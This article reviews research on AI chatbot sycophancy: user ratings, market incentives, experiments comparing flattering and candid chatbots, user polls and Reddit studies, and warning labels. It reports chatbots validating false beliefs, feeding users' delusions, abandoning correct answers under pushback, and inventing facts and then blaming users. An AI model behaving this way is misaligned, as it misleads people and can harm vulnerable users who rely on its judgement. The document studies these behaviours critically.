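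When users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had drafted, the share of thumbs-up fell well below average, and some wrote that they regretted what they had done. But users who had come to hold false beliefs continued to give above-average ratings. Bad experiences may therefore not always turn people against flattery, since someone whose false theory Claude has confirmed may not realize that anything went wrong, and may even feel grateful.

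The ratings can't show that validation caused the approval. A thumbs-up covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more candid one. People who discuss emotional problems may also be more likely to thank a chatbot whatever it tells them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested whether a preference model of the kind used in training would push Claude towards the disempowering conversations that users seemed to like. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the model scored highest. Choosing answers by these scores made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common.

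### From ratings to the market

Cheng and colleagues conclude that "it is unlikely that market forces alone will mitigate" the harm. Their results support this, but drawing conclusions about the market from the ratings requires several further steps.

The most obvious gap in the experiments is that they measured whether people said they would use a chatbot again, not whether they did. Saying so takes no effort, and participants were paid for their time. OpenAI's test of HH measured real return visits but didn't isolate the effect of agreement, as the experiments did. Together they make it likely that agreement brings some people back, but neither shows how many.

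Most of the conversations were also short and one-off, so people had little time to tire of the flattery. The best test of this is a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people had 12 conversations about personal matters with the same type of chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot consistently rated the conversations more helpful than the other groups did, and they felt increasingly understood. Dropout rates did not differ between the groups, but participants got a bonus for finishing, so this is weak evidence of satisfaction. The sycophantic group also ended the three weeks slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the group with the neutral chatbot. If people do tire of flattery, it seems to take them longer than three weeks, at least when they see only their own conversations.

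The findings may not apply to everything people use chatbots for. The experiments concentrate on personal dilemmas, where sycophancy is especially common. An Anthropic study that Willison (2026) quotes found it in 25% of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance about relationships, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. But people buy one subscription for everything. Anthropic's data from December 2025 show that about 40% of Claude conversations involved software development and fewer than 8% involved relationships and lifestyle. A programmer may discover within minutes that a chatbot has approved faulty code.

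Even for practical tasks, though, people may not notice sycophancy enough to reject a chatbot for it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a study in which 24 people worked on problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Most could not tell how the two differed. Users like these would have little reason to choose one over the other.

In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the agreeing chatbot endorsed users' actions at a similar rate to the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5 when those models were given the same conversations. Only the disagreeing chatbot differed from what people could already get. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a company would be penalised for telling users they are wrong than that it would gain by flattering them more.

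## Do people want more flattery than chatbots already give?

To find out whether a company would gain by flattering its users more, researchers need to compare an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic version of it. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison, and neither found that people preferred the more sycophantic version.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each, picked at random from a set of 30. The economists took the set from earlier research, so they could not choose tasks to suit a particular result. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on taste or values, such as how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or how much of $3 to give to a stranger.

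Participants first said which way they were leaning on each decision, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. Everyone made three or four decisions in each of three conditions: no chat, a baseline chatbot and a more sycophantic chatbot. The researchers instructed both chatbots to be friendly and brief. The sycophantic one had one extra line of instructions, which told it to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The replies came from either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, chosen at random. Participants knew that the chatbots might differ in style, but not how.

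To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations relevant to the 30 decisions. For example, when people chose how many tables of numbers to count for money, good hourly pay was a reason to take on more tables and boredom was a reason to take on fewer. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the roughly 10,000 chats and marked which considerations the chatbot had raised. An even-handed adviser would raise about as many on each side. The share of considerations that supported the way the person was already leaning was 61.9% with the baseline chatbot and 77.3% with the more sycophantic one.

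This mainly measures one-sided argument rather than praise. Claude also rated each chat for flattery and agreement on scales from 1 to 9, and the more sycophantic chatbot scored higher on both in all 30 tasks. But research assistants who read a sample of 160 chats rated its flattery only about 0.7 points higher, up from 5.4, where 5 is neutral. The more sycophantic chatbot was probably much milder than the version of ChatGPT that said a soggy cereal cafe had potential.

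### What the advice did to people's choices

Advice from the baseline chatbot brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together, whereas pushing them further in the direction they already favoured should have moved them apart. Among people who had no chat, the two groups' average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the advice narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the advice would widen the gap.

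The baseline chatbot's advice probably narrowed the gap because even slanted advice contains useful information. More than a third of the considerations it raised went against the person's leaning. The gap narrowed more in chats where the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing considerations or stated more facts. With the more sycophantic chatbot, most of this narrowing disappeared, and the gap was about as wide as with no advice.

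A narrower gap is not always an improvement. If a generous person gives a stranger less after talking to a chatbot, nobody can say that the decision was better. The tasks with correct answers provide clearer evidence of a benefit, because people's errors on them were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a baseline chat than after no chat.

Both chatbots also made people more certain that they had decided well. On the tasks without a correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the baseline did, even though it stated fewer facts. Someone's confidence after a chat is therefore a poor guide to how much they learned from it.

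### Whether people wanted the same chatbot again

After each chat, people rated how useful and enjoyable it was and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. The researchers acted on one of these choices for a randomly selected 1% of participants. Someone who asked for a different chatbot got the other model with the other instructions. Economists call such a choice incentivised, because a person who answers carelessly may end up with the chatbot they like less.

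| Measure | Average | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.6 points |

People liked the more sycophantic chatbot very slightly less on all three measures, though the 1.5-point drop in repeat choices could be due to chance (p < 0.10). The experiment was large enough to show that the true effect on repeat choices probably lies between a drop of about three points and no change, so people in this setting are unlikely to have wanted more sycophancy to any meaningful degree. They cared much more about which model they got, so a company that wanted them to come back would have done better to give them GPT-5.2 than to make GPT-4o more flattering.

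The choice is better evidence than people's statements about whether they would use a chatbot again, because it could have consequences, though very small ones. A participant had a 1% chance that one of several answers would determine the style of a three-minute chat. Someone deciding whether to keep paying for a subscription has more reason to think about the decision.

It is also hard to tell what people disliked about the more sycophantic chatbot. It gave fewer facts than the baseline and, in tasks with a correct answer, gave that answer less often. People may have rated it lower because it was less informative, not because they minded the approval. A company could add praise to a chatbot's answers without removing information, and this experiment doesn't show that users would object.

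### Who asks for AI advice, and about what

Averages like these could hide a problem if people turn to AI mostly for the decisions where sycophancy does the most harm. To test this, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants before each of the first nine decisions whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about that decision or a later one. As before, the researchers carried out the choice for 1% of participants.

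People were more likely to want a chat about decisions that were complex or had a correct answer, and less likely to want one about decisions that were moral or whose outcome depended on what other people did. The advice narrowed differences by 0.16 standard deviations when people had asked for the chat and by 0.10 when they had not, though this gap may be due to chance. People mostly seem to have wanted help with hard questions, and they showed no sign of seeking out the chats in which sycophancy would sway them most.

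However, the question held the total number of chats fixed, so the answers show which decisions people bring to a chatbot but not whether a flattering chatbot makes them use AI more often. A company that tracks daily active users would want to know whether it does.

Baseline advice narrowed differences by 0.26 standard deviations among the 1,029 participants who used AI tools at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among the rest, so the most frequent users were not the easiest to sway either. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users may have learned to correct for the slant. People who already used AI for personal advice were no more likely than others to move further in the direction they already leaned.

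### Four versions of one assistant

Naveed and Fain tested a wider range of behaviour by making four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no added instructions. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy first, correct mistakes directly and hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. A "soft-sycophantic" version was instructed to affirm the user's view before gently raising any concern, and a "hard-sycophantic" version was instructed never to tell users they were wrong.

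In the first of two studies, 200 people each used one of these versions to discuss whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. The objective version got the lowest ratings. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline.

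The two sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline, which had the highest average satisfaction and trust of the four. Only about 50 people used each version, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. But estimated satisfaction was slightly lower for both sycophantic versions than for the baseline, so there is no sign that the study missed an advantage in satisfaction.

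The versions received similar ratings but differed greatly in reliability. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. The baseline finished with 59.6% of its answers correct, the soft-sycophantic version with 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic version with 8.7%. Without these challenges, all four versions scored about the same on a general knowledge test. The participants could not see this difference because they were discussing opinions, not facts. They did not knowingly choose the less accurate assistant, but a company that relied on their ratings would not have noticed that one version abandoned nearly all its correct answers when challenged.

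Extra sycophancy had no benefit, perhaps partly because the ordinary model had little room to become more flattering. The researchers asked each version of the model for feedback on the same texts, with and without a remark that the user really liked the text. When the ordinary model's two answers differed in positivity, the one that followed the remark was more positive 94.7% of the time. The figures for the two sycophantic versions were slightly lower.

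The objective version's poor ratings are harder to interpret, because it was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short. People may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge they can't separate the two. A version that disagreed just as often but more warmly might have been rated higher.

The researchers did not collect the same ratings in the second study, so it doesn't show how people react to candour about their own work. They asked 198 other people to write two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and to revise them using an assistant's feedback. People with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline. The final emails, graded by another AI model, did not differ significantly in quality between the four versions of the assistant. The tasks were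 easy, so candid feedback may have had little to improve.

### How strongly people's choices favour agreement

The data that companies use for training also suggest limited demand for more flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In all three of their datasets, the most common result was that the preferred and rejected answers got the same grade. This happened in 39.6% of comparisons in the Anthropic data, 51.8% in Chatbot Arena and 69.8% in the five-country dataset.

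If people had been getting as much agreement as they liked best, the more agreeable of two differing answers should have won about half the time. Excluding ties, it won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and about 52% in the third. So voters in the first two leaned towards more agreement than the average answer gave them. But the answers also differed in other ways, and much of the lean came from cases where the user was right. The Anthropic data date from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether people want more agreement than today's models provide.

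People's preference for agreement also varied with the situation. In Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of agreeable answers grew from 7.8 percentage points when little was at stake for the user to 16.3 when a lot was. In the Anthropic data, it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 as the stakes rose. Chatbot Arena voters were judging answers to their own questions, whereas Anthropic's paid raters were playing the part of a user, which may explain some of the difference. Users who seemed less open to disagreement preferred validation more strongly. Any preferred level of agreement is therefore an average over very different people and situations.

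### A preferred level of agreement

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which people clearly preferred agreement, but the studies made different comparisons. Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. compared an agreeing chatbot with alternatives that were less agreeable than the products people normally use. Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models they checked.

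Ratings therefore fall when a chatbot becomes much less agreeable than usual, and stay flat or fall slightly when it becomes more so. This suggests that people have a preferred level of agreement, close to what chatbots now provide. Conlon and Schwardmann raise the same possibility, calling this level a "bliss point", the economists' term for the amount beyond which people would rather not have more. The idea is an inference from several studies that used different models, tasks and questions. None of them let the same people try a full range of versions and choose their favorite.

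A four-week experiment on warmth is the clearest evidence that people can have too much of a pleasant trait in a chatbot, although warmth is not the same as agreement. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal (−1) to very warm and eager to befriend the user (+1), and assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version every weekday. People found the moderately warm versions the most engaging and likeable. The median model released in 2025 was also moderately warm, scoring 0.28 on the same scale.

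The same experiment shows why ratings may not predict use. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Yet people's sadness at ending their conversations grew over the month, and faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. A company might therefore conclude from satisfaction scores that its chatbot was too warm, even if return visits suggested that it wasn't warm enough.

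People may also object only to some kinds of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures how obsequious (fawning), excited and uncritically agreeable people find a chatbot. People who found the chatbot obsequious tended to trust it less and were less inclined to use it, while those who found it excited tended to trust it more. Uncritical agreement was unrelated to trust or willingness to use the chatbot. These are correlations, but they suggest that users may have a limit for fawning and no clear limit for agreement.

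### How far the inference holds

The strongest evidence that people want more flattery than chatbots now give is that test users came back more often to HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. HH's other improvements may explain this. Still, these were real users asking their own questions, while the experiments that found no demand for extra sycophancy used short chats about topics the researchers chose.

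The choice of topics matters because people probably value agreement more when the subject is their own conduct, as the Chatbot Arena votes on moral and interpersonal claims suggest. None of Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks asked participants about a quarrel, a relationship or something they regretted. Baseline advice narrowed differences less than half as much in tasks with a moral side as in other tasks, though this result may be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions tied to people's identity.

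Politics may be similar. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people discussed subjects such as gun rights and abortion with an ordinary chatbot, a validating one or a disagreeable one, as Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because of the validation. They also considered those chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. People who mistake agreement for neutrality are unlikely to feel that a chatbot agrees with them too much.

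Even on everyday topics, the evidence fits a plateau about as well as a peak. A peak would mean that users penalize a company for adding sycophancy, but the penalties in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were tiny, and Naveed and Fain found no statistically significant ones. On a plateau, a company would gain nothing by making its chatbot more agreeable, but users wouldn't penalize it if this happened by accident, so their ratings would do little to stop a model from becoming less reliable.

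The amount of flattery people prefer could also change. Companies may have arrived at the current level by training on users' choices, in which case it reflects what people already wanted. But people may also like this level because they are used to it, and they could come to want more as models become more sycophantic.

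## How many people notice the flattery, and what do they do about it?

In a single poll from May 2026, about a third of Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes said they had noticed it agreeing with them too much. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of all chatbot users. News coverage, jokes and online discussions show that awareness has spread well beyond researchers, but they don't show how far. The discussions also show how people notice a chatbot's sycophancy and what they do next.

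### A poll of people who confide in AI

In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use chatbots for emotional or social purposes. The polling firm YouGov found them by screening a larger sample of online adults, of whom 27% qualified. The survey asked whether AI "ever" seemed to do any of seven things. Of these, "agree with you too much" was the most common choice, at 35%. AI seemed to want to keep them talking, according to 27% of respondents, and 38% chose none of the seven.

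By these figures, at least 9% of online US adults have noticed chatbots agreeing too much. The true share is probably much higher, because the survey didn't ask people who use chatbots only for work or looking things up. About half of US adults use chatbots and a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

The word "ever" means that someone who noticed once counts the same as someone who is annoyed every day. The question also measures what people have noticed in their own conversations, so someone who has read about sycophancy but thinks their own chatbot is honest would not have chosen that answer.

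Adults under 45 were more likely to notice the flattery than older adults (40% versus 23%), while Democrats and Republicans barely differed. Heavy users noticed it more often than light users, but they were much more attached to AI.

| | Low usage | Moderate usage | High usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI seems to agree with them too much | 23% | 34% | 39% |
| AI is very helpful with personal decisions | 11% | 15% | 43% |
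| Would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot | 6% | 14% | 44% |

Many of the people who noticed too much agreement must also be people who would miss talking to AI, though the published tables don't show the overlap. Only 18% of heavy users would not miss it at all. Even if all of them had noticed too much agreement, more than half of the heavy users who noticed would still miss talking to AI at least a bit.

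People can notice the flattery and still use AI heavily. Noticing may still drive some people away, but the sample was unlikely to include anyone who had already given up AI for personal matters. Heavy users also have more chances to notice the flattery.

### Headlines and jokes

The press kept covering the subject after the April 2025 rollback. That July, Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) quoted Julia Freeland Fisher, an education researcher, who found it "no surprise that there's demand for flattery" when people are constantly at risk of being judged online. Later coverage focused more on harm. In Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026), Ahmed, of the University of Toronto, calls sycophancy a "slow and invisible dark side of AI", because people who are always told they are right stop questioning their decisions.

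Editors run the stories they find interesting, so the number of articles doesn't show how many readers took them in. Ye and colleagues found that searches for "sycophancy" had risen sharply. Those searches come closer to measuring public interest, but they miss everyone who calls the habit "glazing" or complains about a yes-man. Press attention can still affect companies even if users don't change what they do. When Fortune (2026) covered the study by Cheng and colleagues, none of the companies commented on it directly, but Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy.

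By August 2025, AI flattery was familiar enough for a television comedy to mock it. In "Sickofancy", an episode of *South Park* first broadcast on 20 August, Randy Marsh takes his troubles to ChatGPT, which praises every idea he has. His wife Sharon points out that it praises everything, but he carries on. She finally gets through to him by imitating its fawning tone. Programmers also joked about "You're absolutely right!", a phrase Anthropic's Claude often used when someone corrected it.

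Jokes like these depend on viewers recognising the flattery, so the writers must have expected many of them to. But Randy is the last to notice it, and a viewer could laugh at him without suspecting that their own chatbot flatters them.

### How users catch it

The most detailed account of how people notice sycophancy comes from a study of Reddit discussions, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana searched r/ChatGPT, which has 11.2 million members, for 73 terms related to sycophancy. They used a long list because many people describe the behavior without knowing the word. The search found 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments, written by 54,014 users between July and December 2025. The researchers read some of these discussions closely and sorted them into themes.

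They also published percentages based on counting words on prepared lists. By this method, about 10% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9.5% expressed serious concern. These figures don't show that users are evenly divided, or estimate how common a view is among ChatGPT users or even on Reddit. Word lists are poor at recognising sarcasm, and the researchers chose this forum partly because it had more posts about sycophancy than others.

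Flattery is easiest to spot in the wording. Users describe answers that open with "Beautiful" or "Perfect" and then congratulate them on the question. Some also regard the closing offer of further help as a trick to keep them talking.

Catching false agreement takes more effort. One person who was relying on ChatGPT to plan a startup deliberately gave it weak business ideas, and it supported all of them. Others gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, which sometimes criticised what ChatGPT had praised. Some people reworded their questions to see if the answer changed. One user asked whether a banana could have made them ill, mentioning that they had read about reactions, and got an alarming answer about allergies. When they asked about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, the answer was more balanced. This is weaker evidence of flattery than it seems, because the questions differ and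 someone who feels ill may need to hear about allergies.

Most of these methods work best for people who need them least. The startup planner could recognise the bad advice only because the ideas were deliberately bad. Comparing two chatbots doesn't help if both are too agreeable. For a quarrel, a better test is to tell a chatbot the story from the other person's side, but few people who want support are likely to think of it.

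Users can also be wrong about what they have noticed. One wrote that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that the sycophancy began after May, which seems inconsistent with OpenAI's withdrawal of an April update for flattery. Another blamed the instruction to match the user's "vibe", although OpenAI had said this was not the cause. Complaints may also continue after the behaviour stops. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users consider ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, but the writer's five tests did not support this.

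Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, looked at users' complaints in more detail. They used the same Reddit data, so their study doesn't independently confirm the first, but it shows that the person who notices the flattery is often someone other than the user. People wrote about a friend who believed they were a prophet, and a mother so used to ChatGPT's approval that she became hostile when anyone disagreed with her. One man sent ChatGPT photos of his meals for approval and became very angry when his therapist told him to stop using it. A company that surveyed only its users would probably have heard no complaint from this man.

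Some users complained of the opposite of flattery, saying that ChatGPT had invented facts and then, when they objected, told them they had misunderstood.

### Living with it

Many of the remedies people describe let them keep using the same product. The most popular seems to be custom instructions, which ChatGPT applies to every conversation. People tell it to challenge faulty reasoning, give it the role of a critic, or write their questions in a cold, technical tone to hide the answer they hope for. One user wrote that the flattery had fallen to a tolerable level after several weeks of adjustments. Most users probably won't do that much work.

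Telling a chatbot to stop flattering doesn't always work. In her *Irish Times* column *I've told AI countless times to quit that servile tone*, Eastwood (2026) complains that the chatbot responds to her requests by snivelling. Some Reddit users also thought that such instructions made the model less intelligent.

Other people start a fresh chat, or borrow an account that has no memory of their project. One writer used a partner's account to ask ChatGPT for an expert evaluation of their book, without indicating that the user had written it. This addresses one cause of flattery by removing the information a chatbot would use to tailor its answer to the writer.

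Some people skip the compliments, including a Reddit user who described having learned to look past them to where the answer begins. This removes the irritation, but the advice that follows may still be as one-sided as the praise.

Others stopped trusting ChatGPT with their feelings or personal decisions, where sycophancy probably does the most harm. They kept using it for practical tasks, so they would still count as daily active users.

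Some users switch products. One moved to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude. This quote has the same user number as the startup planner's, and the same person also describes instructing ChatGPT to push back. This user seems to have noticed the problem, tested for it, tried to fix it and then left, which is roughly what the optimistic view of the market requires. But three of the study's most useful examples therefore come from one unusually determined user.

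### People who see the flattery and like it

Some people notice flattery and still accept it. Some of the Reddit users who defended ChatGPT's validation were isolated, had low self-esteem or were recovering from trauma. They wrote that it had helped them recognise abuse, get through a mental health crisis or manage autistic meltdowns, and a few credited it with saving their lives. One compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the acceptance that the psychologist Carl Rogers thought a therapist should offer every client. People like these had the most to lose from a less validating model, and some later complained that GPT-5 was cold.

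Their accounts deserve serious attention, but they can't show whether an equally kind chatbot that was more willing to disagree would have helped as much. Many may have valued their chatbot's warmth and patience more than its agreement. They may also be the most vulnerable to harm, and other users in the same discussions worried about them becoming dependent.

In the TechRadar article *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, Becca Caddy, a journalist who dislikes chatbots' flattery, interviews people who enjoy it. One interviewee, whom Caddy calls Claire, considers ChatGPT too sycophantic to trust and rolls her eyes at its praise, but still enjoys it. Luca, who felt undervalued at work, knew that the chatbot was only confirming what he already thought and still found it "oddly therapeutic". Both already recognized the flattery, so telling them that chatbots flatter would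 have added nothing. It would take an experiment to establish whether people who see through flattery are also less swayed by it.

All of Caddy's interviewees who had relied heavily on AI during a difficult time told her that its validation eventually began to feel hollow. Luca wondered whether the AI was "love bombing" him and toned down its personality settings. Abbey, who had been using ChatGPT to discuss a difficult manager, pasted in a conversation, and it mistakenly took the manager's side. She concluded that it would have agreed with her however badly she had behaved.

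These stories suggest that some people tire of flattery, although participants in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues showed no sign of it. Abbey's realisation resembles what may have happened in April 2025, when screenshots let users see ChatGPT praising everyone else. But Caddy quotes only six people, and those who still rely on a chatbot's approval may be less willing to discuss it with a journalist. Caddy doesn't describe any of the six as having given up AI, but knows other people who have because they find the tone nauseating.

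### What people say they want

Sycophantic chatbots would be unpopular if people chose chatbots the way they answer surveys. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 answers from people in 75 countries, who each wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave. About half asked for truthfulness, and 18% objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence their opinions.

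People who want truthful answers don't necessarily want disagreement, though. Most of those who asked for truth just wanted correct facts, and Coelho and Hale suggest that some were frustrated by chatbots making things up. Others wanted expert sources, or views they considered unfairly suppressed. Someone could want any of these and still be annoyed when a chatbot criticises their business plan.

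Some respondents came close to asking for sycophancy. One wanted AI to "validate why I may feel certain ways", and another wanted answers that matched their religious views. About 23% asked for help, friendliness or support, and 22% for politeness. Training AI to be warmer tends to make it agree with users more, even though these requests were not for agreement.

The survey also can't show that awareness changed what people want, because its answers date from before April 2025. People were already asking for truthfulness then. To measure a change, researchers would need to have asked similar people the same question before and after the ChatGPT episode. No such comparison seems to exist, and it would show only a change in what people say they want.

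### Whether anyone leaves

No published data show how many people have cancelled a subscription or changed chatbots because of flattery. The Reddit researchers write that "multiple users" moved to other systems, but they don't count them or check whether they stayed away. Companies could ask departing subscribers why they left, but none appears to have released figures on how many cite flattery.

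In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 67% of US adults who never use chatbots thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Flattery may put some of them off, but this figure doesn't show how many, and Americans have other reservations about AI. Majorities think it is advancing too fast and will put their personal information at risk.

Some users may be leaving despite the lack of data, since someone who quietly stops using ChatGPT is unlikely to post about it on r/ChatGPT. People who switch also often have several reasons. The user who moved to Grok liked its honesty but also thought it reasoned better, and might not have switched for honesty alone.

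## Does knowing about flattery stop it from working?

Learning that a chatbot flatters users seems to make people trust it a little less, but experiments have not clearly shown that this knowledge makes them harder to sway. Someone may trust a chatbot less after noticing its flattery, yet still leave the conversation more convinced that they were right to shout at their sister.

### Flattery from computers and shops

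In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received sincere praise, some received flattery and the rest received generic feedback. People in the flattery group knew that the praise had nothing to do with their work. Compared with people who got generic feedback, they still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more.

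The flattered group responded much like the group that received sincere praise. The experiment had only about 14 people per group, so it could easily have missed a difference between those two. It also measured feelings and opinions, so it doesn't show that empty praise changes what people decide.

In experiments published in 2010, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested the effect of flattery that people consciously dismissed. Participants read a leaflet from a new department store that complimented their sense of style. Nearly everyone recognised this as flattery meant to sell clothes, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*. But people given only five seconds to answer each question rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity much more favourably than people who could take their time. Chan and Sengupta concluded that flattery produces an immediate good feeling, which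 remains even when people stop to think and correct for it.

In an experiment summarized by the researchers' university (HKUST, 2010), participants chose between a coupon for a store whose leaflet had flattered them and a coupon for one whose leaflet had not. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later, perhaps because the later group had forgotten their objections but kept the good feeling. People who had first written about one of their own good qualities were less susceptible to the flattery, while those who had written about something they wanted to change were more so.

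A coupon from a fictional shop is very different from advice about a marriage, and one of the studies used only 55 students, according to HKUST. Still, the delay matters for chatbots because someone who dismisses a compliment on Monday might feel more warmly towards the chatbot by Thursday. Experiments that ask for ratings straight after a chat would miss this change.

### Recognising flattery aimed at oneself

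People can tell a more sycophantic chatbot from a less sycophantic one when the difference is large. In tests of *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. They detected uncritical agreement at least as well as fawning. But most people in the small *Invisible Saboteurs* study couldn't tell a highly sycophantic chatbot from a milder one. A questionnaire about sycophancy also prompts people to look for it, which an ordinary conversation doesn't.

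People with strong views find it especially hard to recognise when a chatbot is agreeing with them. In Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, which covered four polarised issues, people took validating chatbots to be unbiased. However, people who didn't notice the agreement weren't always swayed by it. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that ordinary chatbots had no effect on attitudes in those experiments, while the explicitly sycophantic and disagreeable versions sometimes did.

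Suspecting flattery doesn't always protect people from it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) discusses Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, but their delusions kept growing. Two cases can't show how often suspicion helps, because people who become suspicious and stop in time rarely appear in the news.

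### What recognition does to trust

Obvious sycophancy about facts can make people trust a chatbot much less. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT and half used a version designed to agree with them. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it after that. Of those given ordinary ChatGPT, 94% used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 58% of those given the sycophantic version. Trust ratings rose in the first group and fell in the second.

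Some participants never saw the correct answers, so they couldn't have lost trust in the chatbot by learning that it was wrong. Sixteen of them followed the sycophantic version on all three questions, and 15 of those 16 said afterwards that it was unreliable. Many of them may have kept their own guess rather than followed advice they distrusted, because a chatbot that agrees with your first answer gives you nothing new to follow. The agreement was also highly exaggerated, and the experiment took place before most people had heard of AI sycophancy.

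Subtler agreement can increase trust, depending on the tone. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Each version began with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. Two then took the person's side, while the other two continued to give both sides. In each pair, one version praised the person with phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", and the other had a neutral, professional tone.

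Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, including whether it was pretending in order to please its users. The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale, where higher means more authentic.

| | Took the user's side | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

People found the chatbot more authentic when it agreed without praise than when it gave a balanced discussion, but praise seems to have made its agreement look insincere. Sun and Wang found that people who saw the chatbot as more authentic also trusted it more. But praise also made the chatbot seem more like a person, which increased trust, so its overall effect on trust was mixed. The interaction between tone and agreement was only modestly significant (p = 0.033), and the experiment covered only one topic, which few people feel defensive about.

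If the result holds more widely, complaints about flattery may do little to protect users. The praise that people mock is also a sign that the chatbot may be telling them what they want to hear. If a company removed the praise but left the agreement, people might trust the chatbot more despite having less reason to. However, participants' attitudes to driverless cars didn't change significantly overall, so higher trust did not necessarily make the chatbot more persuasive.

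### Warning labels

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of whether awareness protects people's judgement, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They analysed answers from 2,610 people who had discussed a conflict of their own with the same kind of agreeing chatbot as in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Only the banner above the chat varied.

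One group saw no banner, and a second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any measure. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues had found that an AI label didn't reduce the influence of an agreeing reply.

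The two sycophancy warnings did change what people thought of the chatbot. The table shows their effects in standard deviations, compared with no banner.

| Effect on | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its ability | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
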